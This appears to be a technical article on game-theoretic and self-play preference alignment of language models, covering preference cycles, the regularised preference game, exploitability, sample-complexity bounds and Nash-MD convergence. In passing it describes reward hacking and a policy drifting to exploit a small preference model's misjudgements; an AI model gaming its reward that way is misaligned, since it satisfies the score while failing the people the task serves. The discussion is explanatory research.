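# Finite-sample guarantees for self-play and game-theoretic alignment methods

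## Alignment as a game between two policies

Game-theoretic alignment is a family of methods for training language models to produce responses that people prefer. A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Most preference training adjusts the policy until its responses earn high scores from a learned scoring function. Instead of using scores, game-theoretic methods have two policies answer the same prompt and reward each one according to how often a rater prefers its response to the other's. The goal is to find a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In practice, one model usually acts as both policies and trains against its own outputs, which is why this is called self-play.

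### Training on comparisons

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better, whether or not the method uses scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward, but for most tasks of interest nobody can write down a good reward. Hand-written rewards also invite reward hacking, where the system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. A comparison is much easier to supply than a demonstration, and the rater need not be able to do the task well.

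The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts comparisons into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which each response $y$ has a score $r(y)$ and the difference in scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers one response to another:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by about 2.2 is preferred with probability 0.9. Engineers fit the scores to the observed comparisons, then train the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model before preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate scoring model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, as Wu, Sun and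 colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

That assumption ranks all responses on a single scale. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so the scores cannot represent a preference for C over A.

### Why preferences can run in a circle

A group can easily break this rule even when every member obeys it. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This cycle is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, a scoring function can agree with the majority on every pair if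 and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. The result covers every scoring function, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another scoring formula would not solve the problem.

It is less clear how often cycles occur in practice. When Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% were cyclic. They also prove that with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response is more than a fixed factor more attractive than any other. That seems a poor description of a factual question with one right answer and many wrong ones. A cycle also may not matter if another response beats every response in it, as happens in one of their examples with a cycle of three.

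Much preference training now uses a model as the rater, so the consistency of AI judges matters too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of preferences over long answers, reports three-way cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are only weak evidence that the judges' underlying preferences are cyclic, because a judge with a consistent but noisy ranking could produce the same figures. Even deciding every comparison by coin flip would produce cycles in only a quarter of all triples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores a different explanation, in which one model's choices come from several coherent orderings and the cycles appear when the choices are pooled, much as in Condorcet's population.

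A general preference model avoids the problem by estimating $P(y \succ y')$ directly for each pair, which lets it represent cycles. The only constraint is that $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ sum to one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest building such a model by prompting a language model to choose the better of two responses and then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another design, which represents each response as a vector and uses the two vectors to compute a number that changes sign when the responses are swapped.

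A second argument for modelling pairs bears on limited data. Munos and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which policy generated the responses in the training data. Pairwise probabilities don't depend on that policy if the data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough. They concede that some dependence remains with finite data, because the model fits well only where it has comparisons to learn from.

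### The preference game

The win rate of a policy $\pi$ against a policy $\pi'$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first policy's response, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies generate:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

In the preference game each of two players picks a policy and receives its win rate against the other. The two payoffs always sum to one, which makes this a constant-sum game. It is also symmetric, since swapping the players swaps the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, and von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that this game has one in which both players use the same policy

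$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least one half against every opponent. In older work on voting and on learning from comparisons, the same object has other names, including "von Neumann winner" and "minimax winner". *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the second term.

The running example has one prompt and three responses. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7.

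| Win probability of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

(A population of consistent rankers cannot quite produce these numbers. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.1. Read the table as a general preference model, for instance a judge that attends to different qualities in different pairs.)

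The uniform policy, which gives each response a third of the time, is the equilibrium. Every column of the table averages to 0.5, so the uniform policy wins half the time against A, B and C, and therefore against any mixture of them. Every other policy loses more than half the time to at least one of the three responses. If a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, an opponent who always answers C wins at rate $0.5 + 0.2(a-b)$, and the rates for A and B are $0.5 + 0.2(b-c)$ and $0.5 + 0.2(c-a)$. Keeping all three rates at or below one half requires $a \le b \le c \le a$, so the three probabilities must be equal.

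The equilibrium is a mixture here because every response loses to at least one other. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats each of the others. In that case, the game and a good scoring model select the same response.

Real training does not land exactly on the equilibrium, so theorems need a measure of distance from it. Exploitability is the usual one:

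$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Exploitability measures how far below one half a policy's win rate falls against its strongest opponent. The policy "always A" wins 0.3 of the time against its strongest opponent, "always C", so its exploitability is 0.2. The uniform policy has exploitability zero. Many papers instead report the duality gap, which Wu and colleagues write as the strongest opponent's win rate minus the policy's own win rate in that match. For "always A" this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a symmetric game the duality gap is twice the exploitability, so comparing two theorems without checking which measure each uses can introduce an error of a factor of two.

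Exploitability is an average over prompts, so a policy with exploitability 0.2 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest has an overall exploitability of only 0.02. The minimum in its definition runs over all possible opponents, and nobody can search all of them for a real language model. Testing a trained policy against five rivals can therefore give only a lower bound on its exploitability, and an upper bound has to come from a theorem.

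### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Most practical methods play a modified game, for a reason that has to do with data. A preference model learns from responses that some existing policy produced, and it may be badly wrong about responses unlike those. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters: a policy that trains against it for many rounds can wander to responses that PairRM misjudges, and then optimise the misjudgement. The standard remedy is to charge each player for distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

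$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The first player's payoff in the regularised game is then

$$V_\beta(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

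where the number $\beta > 0$, the KL strength, sets the price of drifting. A player pays for its own drift and collects for its opponent's, so the payoffs still sum to one.

The original game can have many equilibria. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium policy. The regularised game has exactly one, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. To see why, start from the condition that an equilibrium must satisfy, in the form that Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) give in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*:

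$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

The equilibrium policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. Now suppose that two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy the condition. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by $\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)$ and sum over responses. The left side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)$. The right side is $1/\beta$ times

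$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1),$$

which is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. Two divergences that are never negative sum to zero, so both are zero and the policies are the same. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by the same cancellation in slightly different clothing. With β = 0 the argument has nothing to work with, since the divergence terms drop out.

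Regularisation makes the equilibrium unique but can shift it away from that of the original game. If the reference policy in the three-response example is uniform, the equilibrium stays uniform for every β. Suppose instead that the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and set β = 0.1. Solving the condition numerically gives a policy of roughly 58% A, 8% B and 34% C. This policy is unbeatable in the regularised game, but its exploitability in the original game is about 0.10, half that of "always A". Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, call this bias unavoidable for methods that rely on regularisation. A guarantee therefore has to specify which game it uses to measure exploitability.

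### Self-play

Computing the equilibrium directly would require a table like the one above covering every possible response to every prompt. Self-play instead approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a rater or preference model compares them with an opponent's responses, and training makes the winning responses more probable. The opponent may be the current policy, an earlier version, or a blend of several. It should not stay fixed permanently, because a policy that trains only to beat the reference policy learns a best reply to that one opponent, and as Munos and colleagues observe, a third policy could still exploit that reply.

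One model is enough because the game is symmetric, and two players who started from the same policy and followed the same rule would make the same moves. Horwitz and colleagues stress the benefit of not needing a second copy, which is considerable when the model has billions of parameters.

The generic update, which goes back to work on repeated games in the 1990s, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$:

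$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

The number η is the step size. The same update has a second description, which *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) uses: the new policy maximises its win rate against the current one, minus a charge of $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current one. That charge ties each round to the round before. It is separate from the β penalty, which ties every round to the reference policy. For the regularised game the update becomes

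$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

and a policy that gives every response some probability and that this rule leaves unchanged satisfies the equilibrium condition above.

One round of the unregularised update in the three-response example shows why convergence needs a proof. The policy starts at 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. Against it, A wins 50% of the time, B 36% and C 64%. With η = 1, the new policy is about 79.8% A, 8.7% B and 11.5% C, and it beats the old one 50.4% of the time. But its exploitability rises slightly, from 0.140 to 0.142, because the update also took weight from B, the one response that beats C. Once C is common, the update will favour B, and after that A. A policy can therefore improve on its predecessor in every round and still circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

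All of this assumes exact win rates, but in a real run they are estimates. Wu and colleagues, for instance, sample a few responses per prompt, compare them with one another using the preference model PairRM, and take each response's average result as its win rate. They then fit the next policy to these estimates by least squares. Every round adds error from the small sample, the preference model and the fit, and the next round starts from the resulting policy.

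A satisfactory finite-sample guarantee would bound the exploitability of the policy that such a method returns after a finite number of rounds and comparisons. It would specify the game and the probability with which the bound holds, and one could calculate the bound for a run of realistic size.

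## Finite rounds, finite samples, and what a guarantee must state

Few published theorems meet that standard, because most describe an idealised training run. Researchers often call such results asymptotic, a word that covers three separate idealisations. A theorem may assume infinitely many rounds of training. It may assume infinitely many comparisons in each round, which makes every win rate, and so every update, exact. It may also assume that the model can represent whatever policy the update calls for.

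A finite-time guarantee bounds the error after $T$ rounds of exact updates. Munos and colleagues proved that the error of their algorithm, Nash-MD, shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. More recently, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that the duality gap of their algorithm shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm trains a policy to be robust to a range of preference probabilities around a central estimate. In both results, $T$ counts updates. Ahmed and colleagues take the central estimate as given and let the user choose the width of the range, so their rate doesn't depend on how many comparisons went into the estimate.

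The three-response example shows that an algorithm can achieve such a rate and still converge to a bad policy. Suppose an engineer fills in the table from ten comparisons per pair and then runs an algorithm that provably converges. In the true game C beats A with probability 0.7, but in ten comparisons C wins four or fewer about 5% of the time. If that happens while the other two pairs come out right, A beats both B and C in the fitted table. The algorithm then converges to "always A", which is as exploitable as any policy in the true game, and extra rounds only bring it closer to that policy. The chance that at least one of the three pairs comes out reversed is about 14%.

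A model that cannot represent the true preferences remains wrong even with unlimited data. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this cycle, with equal amounts of data on each pair, gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Every policy, including "always A", is then an equilibrium of the fitted game. Theorems exclude this case by assuming realisability, meaning that the true preference function, or the ideal policy update, is in the class of models being fitted.

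Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, find that most of the literature gives only finite-time guarantees. Most analyses take the preference game as "fixed and known" and study how quickly a procedure computes its equilibrium. They cite seven such papers and three that analyse learning from comparisons. In a real run, the payoffs can be learned only through costly queries, and the current policy determines which responses get compared, so a poor policy can also collect poor data.

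In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) separated computing the equilibrium of a known game, which they call an optimisation question, from the statistical question of finding the equilibrium of a game that has to be learned. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise counts updates and queries to the rater separately. The statistical question is older than language-model alignment. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) gave algorithms that learn the equilibrium policy from noisy comparisons, with bounds on their regret.

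### Four sources of error

Consider a method that fits a preference model $\hat P$ to some comparisons, plays $T$ rounds of the regularised game that $\hat P$ defines, and returns a policy $\hat\pi$. Let $P^\circ$ be the best approximation to the true preferences $P$ within the model class, and let $\pi'$ be the strongest opponent of $\hat\pi$ in the original, unregularised game. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\hat\pi) \le \underbrace{\text{exploitability}_\beta(\hat\pi;\hat P)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\max|\hat P-P^\circ|}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\max|P^\circ-P|}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{regularisation}},$$

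where each maximum runs over all pairs of responses.

The proof first replaces $P$ by $\hat P$, which changes the win rate of $\hat\pi$ against $\pi'$ by at most the largest error on any pair. That error is at most the sum of the sampling and approximation terms. In the fitted regularised game, $\hat\pi$ scores at least one half minus its exploitability there. Converting that score back into a plain win rate adds $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The added term is nonnegative, so dropping it preserves the lower bound and gives the inequality.

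More rounds reduce the optimisation error, and more comparisons reduce the sampling error. A richer model class reduces the approximation error but usually raises the sampling error, because there are more candidates to tell apart. The regularisation bias changes only with β. In the earlier example with a reference policy of 80% A and β = 0.1, this bias accounts for all of the exploitability because the preferences and the solution were exact.

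The last term of the inequality can be very loose. In that example the strongest opponent is "always C", which the reference policy gives 10% of the time, so the term is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. A response a few hundred words long might have a probability of $e^{-300}$ under the reference policy. If the strongest opponent always gives that response, the term is 30, even though the quantity being bounded can never exceed 0.5. Authors avoid this problem by stating their guarantees for the regularised game, but those guarantees don't establish how often the policy would lose to an opponent that faces no penalty. Chen and colleagues don't regularise at all, though their convergence theorem assumes exact preferences.

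When a method fits each new policy to fresh comparisons, every round introduces new sampling and approximation errors, and a bound must also show that these errors do not build up.

### What a theorem has to name

A finite-sample theorem is usable only if its authors name the measure of quality, the number of comparisons, the failure probability, the complexity of the model class, the coverage condition, the dependence on β and the computation that the method assumes. Ye and colleagues fit most of this into one line. For a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ their policy's exploitability in the regularised game is at most

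$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate preference functions, one of which is assumed to be true. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage, and it can be very large if the data come from policies that rarely produce the responses that matter.

Even once the game is fixed, the measure of quality needs care, because a policy can have low exploitability and still be very different from the equilibrium. If response A is preferred to response B with probability 0.505 but the estimate is 0.495, the equilibrium changes from "always A" to "always B", yet the exploitability of "always B" is only 0.005. Ahmed and colleagues call such a policy a "fragile consensus", since its apparent advantage is within the noise. The mistake hardly affects win rates, but it matters a good deal if A and B differ in some respect that the rater overlooks. In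 the regularised game, the equilibrium shifts only slightly. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the true equilibrium gives A about 51% of the time and the estimated one about 49%.

When the failure probability δ appears inside a logarithm, reducing it takes relatively few extra comparisons. With a million candidate functions, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% in the bound above takes about 23% more. Some theorems bound only the expected error. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for instance, bounds the expected sum of duality gaps over a run. If only the expected error ε is known, Markov's inequality guarantees an error of at most 20ε at 95% confidence.

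Many bounds become uninformative for language models because they depend on the complexity of the model class. With a million candidate preference models, $C = 1$ and 95% confidence, the bound of Ye and colleagues guarantees an exploitability of 0.01 after about 5.4 million comparisons. Now take a preference model the size of PairRM, with 16-bit parameters, and count every setting of them as a separate candidate. The logarithm in the bound rises from about 17 to 4.4 billion, and the number of comparisons required rises to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. This count is crude because many of those settings compute nearly the same function. Sharper measures of complexity exist, but someone has to evaluate one for the model in question before the theorem gives a number.

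The dependence on β can outweigh everything else. Suppose one response beats every other with certainty, the others all tie with each other, and the reference policy produces the winning response with odds of $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. The equilibrium condition then implies that the equilibrium policy produces that response half the time. For β = 0.1, the reference policy produces it about once in 150 draws. For β = 0.01, it does so about once in 5 × 10²¹ draws, and a method that samples only from policies close to the reference will almost certainly never draw it. Nan and colleagues set β to 0.0025 or less in their experiments.

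*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the same limit on how far the equilibrium can move from the reference policy to prove a regret bound of order $\log T$ for a method that always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate, with no deliberate exploration. But the constant in this bound can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, which a theorem that gives only the order in $T$ does not show. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds that as the penalty weakens, this exponential eventually dominates the bound for greedy sampling, and deliberate exploration then has the better guarantee.

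A method that needs few comparisons can still be computationally impossible to run. Ye and colleagues assume a minimax oracle, a subroutine that solves any fitted preference game exactly. Dudík and colleagues' lowest-regret algorithm needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies under consideration, which rules it out for a language model.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

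Theorems about methods that collect comparisons as they train usually bound the regret, which is the sum of the exploitabilities of the policies used in all rounds. A regret bound can be turned into a guarantee for a single policy by returning the average iterate, a mixture that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and answers with that round's policy. The mixture's exploitability is at most the regret divided by $T$, because one opponent facing the whole mixture does no better than a separate best opponent for each round. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls this step online-to-batch conversion.

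If the regret is at most $c\sqrt{T}$, the mixture's exploitability is at most $c/\sqrt{T}$, and reaching an exploitability of ε takes $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If the regret is at most $c\log T$, $c/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. With $c = 1$ and ε = 0.01, the first case takes 10,000 rounds and the second about 650.

Both orders come from adding up exploitability as the estimates improve. After $t$ comparisons, a typical estimate has an error of about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If exploitability is proportional to this error, the regret is a sum of terms $1/\sqrt{t}$, which grows like $2\sqrt{T}$. If it is proportional to the square of the error, the terms are $1/t$ and the sum grows like $\log T$.

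Regularisation makes exploitability scale with the square of the estimation error. In the two-response game above, where the estimate was off by 0.01, the regularised exploitability of the estimated equilibrium is only 0.000125, and doubling the error would roughly quadruple it. Lee and colleagues prove that the square appears for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola), not only the KL divergence, though their proof assumes a particular form for the preferences. Logarithmic growth can also occur without a penalty. The bound in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* is of order $\sqrt{T}$ in general, but of order $\log T$ when the game has a unique equilibrium consisting of a single response.

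The guarantee from this conversion is for the mixture. Serving a mixture requires keeping the models from all rounds, whereas engineers normally deploy only the last one. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, but identifying it requires estimating each policy's exploitability. Ye and colleagues propose choosing it with a validation set.

Also, $T$ equals the number of comparisons only if each round uses one. The main algorithm of Nan and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ but uses on the order of $t^3$ comparisons in round $t$, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds require roughly $1/\varepsilon^8$ comparisons.

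### The tabular case

With one prompt and a short list of responses, a complete finite-sample guarantee takes a few lines. We compare each pair of responses $n$ times, record the fraction of wins in an estimated table $\hat P$, and set the entry for the reverse comparison so that the two sum to one. We then compute an equilibrium $\hat\pi$ of $\hat P$.

Suppose every estimated preference is within $e$ of the truth. A win rate is an average of table entries, so for any opponent $\pi'$

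$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \hat P(\hat\pi \succ \pi') - e \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - e.$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. The exploitability of $\hat\pi$ in the true game is therefore at most $e$. The same argument works for the regularised game, since the KL terms do not depend on the table.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove the corresponding result for general games, with $2e$ in place of $e$. They measure how much a player could gain by switching strategy, and in a general game the estimated payoffs of both the new strategy and the old one can be wrong. In a preference game, a policy wins exactly half the time against itself, whatever the table, so the error in the old strategy's payoff disappears.

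How small is $e$? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value. For one pair, the chance of an error above $e$ is at most $2\exp(-2ne^2)$. The union bound adds up these chances over all $N$ pairs. Setting the total to δ and solving gives

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence this works out as follows.

| Responses | Pairs | Comparisons per pair | Guaranteed exploitability | Comparisons in all |
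|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 0.155 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | about 24,000 | 0.01 | about 72,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 84,000 | 0.01 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The guarantee from 300 comparisons is weak. It bounds exploitability by 0.155, but every policy in the running example already has an exploitability of at most 0.2.

The policy will usually be much better than its guarantee, because the bound has to cover the worst game and an unlucky sample. Suppose the three estimates are 0.75 for A over B, 0.66 for B over C and 0.70 for C over A, with errors typical of 100 comparisons. The equilibrium policy for that table plays A 26% of the time, B 33% and C 41%, and its true exploitability is about 0.03. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in randomly generated games, where estimates were accurate more often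 than the theory predicted.

Tuyls and colleagues did almost the same calculation on records of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They compared three versions of the program, each with one of its three components removed, whose pairs had played 63, 65 and 133 games. The version without the value network was an equilibrium by itself in the resulting table. They concluded that all the estimated win rates were within 0.15 of the truth with probability at least 0.78, so no alternative could gain more than 0.30 over that version. The symmetry argument above improves the 0.30 to 0.15. Even so, more than 250 games were not enough to rule out an opponent among the three that beats that version 65% of the time.

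Better statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of the outcomes, so *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes alternatives based on Bennett's inequality, which takes variance into account. For an accuracy of 0.01, Bennett's inequality requires about a twentieth as many comparisons as Hoeffding's when raters agree on a pair 99% of the time, but almost as many when they are evenly split. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues, who call Hoeffding's bound "statistically intractable" for large games, bound the errors of all entries together instead of one at a time. They also stop sampling entries once their estimates are accurate enough.

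The 4.2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons are for estimating the whole table, which is more than the problem requires. Checking a single given policy takes far fewer, because only its win rates against each of the 1,000 responses need estimating, instead of all 499,500 entries. By the same two inequalities, about 50,000 comparisons per response, or 5 × 10⁷ in all, are enough to bound the policy's exploitability to within 0.01.

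If nothing connects one response to another, though, every method needs more comparisons as the number of responses grows, because a response that nobody has compared might beat all the rest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The KL penalty makes the least likely ones irrelevant, but as the calculation above showed, those with probabilities down to about $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$ can still matter. All this is for one prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues trained their offline baselines on about 60,000 prompts with one pair of responses each.

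A useful bound must therefore rely on structure shared across responses and prompts, so that comparing one pair gives information about others. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe each response by a known list of $d$ features and assume that a single $d \times d$ matrix determines every preference. With 100 features, the matrix contains 4,950 unknown numbers, however many responses there are. Their logarithmic regret bound still contains a factor of $d^4$, which is 10⁸ for 100 features, so shared structure alone does not make the bound small. Shared structure also brings back the assumption of realisability. If no such matrix reproduces the raters' preferences, the difference is approximation error, which further comparisons will not remove.

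## Convergence theorems that assume exact preferences

Even with the exact preference table, finding the equilibrium by self-play takes some care, because an update can increase exploitability. In the three-response example, suppose the policy starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 45% and C wins 55%, so the policy's exploitability is 0.050. One multiplicative update with η = 1 moves the policy to about 50.0% A, 23.8% B and 26.3% C, and raises its exploitability to about 0.052.

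### Why plain self-play circles

The rise is not an accident of the starting point. Write $Z_t$ for the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the update then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) - \eta\,P(\pi\succ\pi_t) + \ln Z_t.$$

An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, and $\pi_t$ wins exactly half the time against itself, so $\ln Z_t \ge \eta/2$. If $\pi$ is the uniform equilibrium, which wins half the time against every policy, the middle term becomes $-\eta/2$, so the divergence from the equilibrium cannot fall. It rises in every round unless the policy is already at the equilibrium.

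In the first round of the example, the divergence rises from 0.0566 to 0.0573. Near the equilibrium, the policy takes about 55 rounds to circle it once, and the divergence roughly doubles with each circuit. With η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 540 rounds and increases the divergence by 7.5%, so a smaller step slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

This argument applies only when the equilibrium gives every response some probability. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy wins more than half the time against any other policy, and plain self-play converges to it. Circling is a problem only when preferences contain cycles, but handling cycles is the main reason to formulate alignment as a game.

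*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2024) tested several methods on a similar three-response cycle with unequal margins of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Plain self-play moved away from the equilibrium. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each put nearly all their probability on one response. A method with a KL penalty converged, but not to the equilibrium of the original game.

### Why the average still converges

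The identity above also shows that the average iterate converges. Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the average exponential of a quantity between 0 and 1, gives $\ln Z_t \le \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Substituting this and adding up all $T$ rounds cancels the intermediate divergences and leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

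Dividing the left side by $T$ gives the margin by which $\pi$ beats the average iterate $\bar\pi$. Let $D$ be the largest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)$ over all opponents $\pi$. With the best step size, $\sqrt{8D/T}$, the exploitability of $\bar\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{D/(2T)}$.

This is the no-regret argument behind SPO, the self-play algorithm in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Regret here is a weaker measure than the sum of exploitabilities, because it compares the policies of all rounds against a single fixed opponent. When the policy cycles, a different response exploits each round's policy, so the sum of exploitabilities grows in proportion to $T$. But no single response does well over a full cycle, so the average policy is hard to exploit.

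With three responses and a uniform start, $D = \ln 3$, and reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds. For a language model, $D$ is much larger. If the strongest opponent always gives a response with probability $e^{-300}$ under the initial policy, $D$ is at least 300, and reaching the same exploitability takes 1.5 million rounds.

Keeping all 5,500 models from those rounds would also take 88 terabytes, at 8 billion parameters per model and two bytes per parameter. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has served such an average.

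Averaging the parameters takes less computation than averaging the output probabilities. Munos and colleagues tried this in Nash-EMA, which keeps an exponential moving average of past parameters. For a neural network, the two averages differ, and the no-regret argument doesn't cover parameter averaging. In their summarisation experiment, the best version of their other algorithm, Nash-MD, won 55% to 73% of comparisons against the four Nash-EMA policies.

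### Nash-MD

Nash-MD makes the last iterate converge, so only one model has to survive training. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of optimisation methods that includes the multiplicative update.) Its target is $\pi^*_\beta$, the equilibrium of the regularised game. In each round the algorithm first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta},$$

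and then takes a multiplicative step from this mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The regularised self-play update given earlier starts from the same mixture but plays against $\pi_t$. The only innovation is the change of opponent, and the proof depends on it.

The proof follows the divergence of the current policy from $\pi^*_\beta$. Taking logarithms in the definition of the mixture gives, for any policy $\pi$,

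$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tilde\pi_t) = (1-\eta_t\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t) + \eta_t\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c_t,$$

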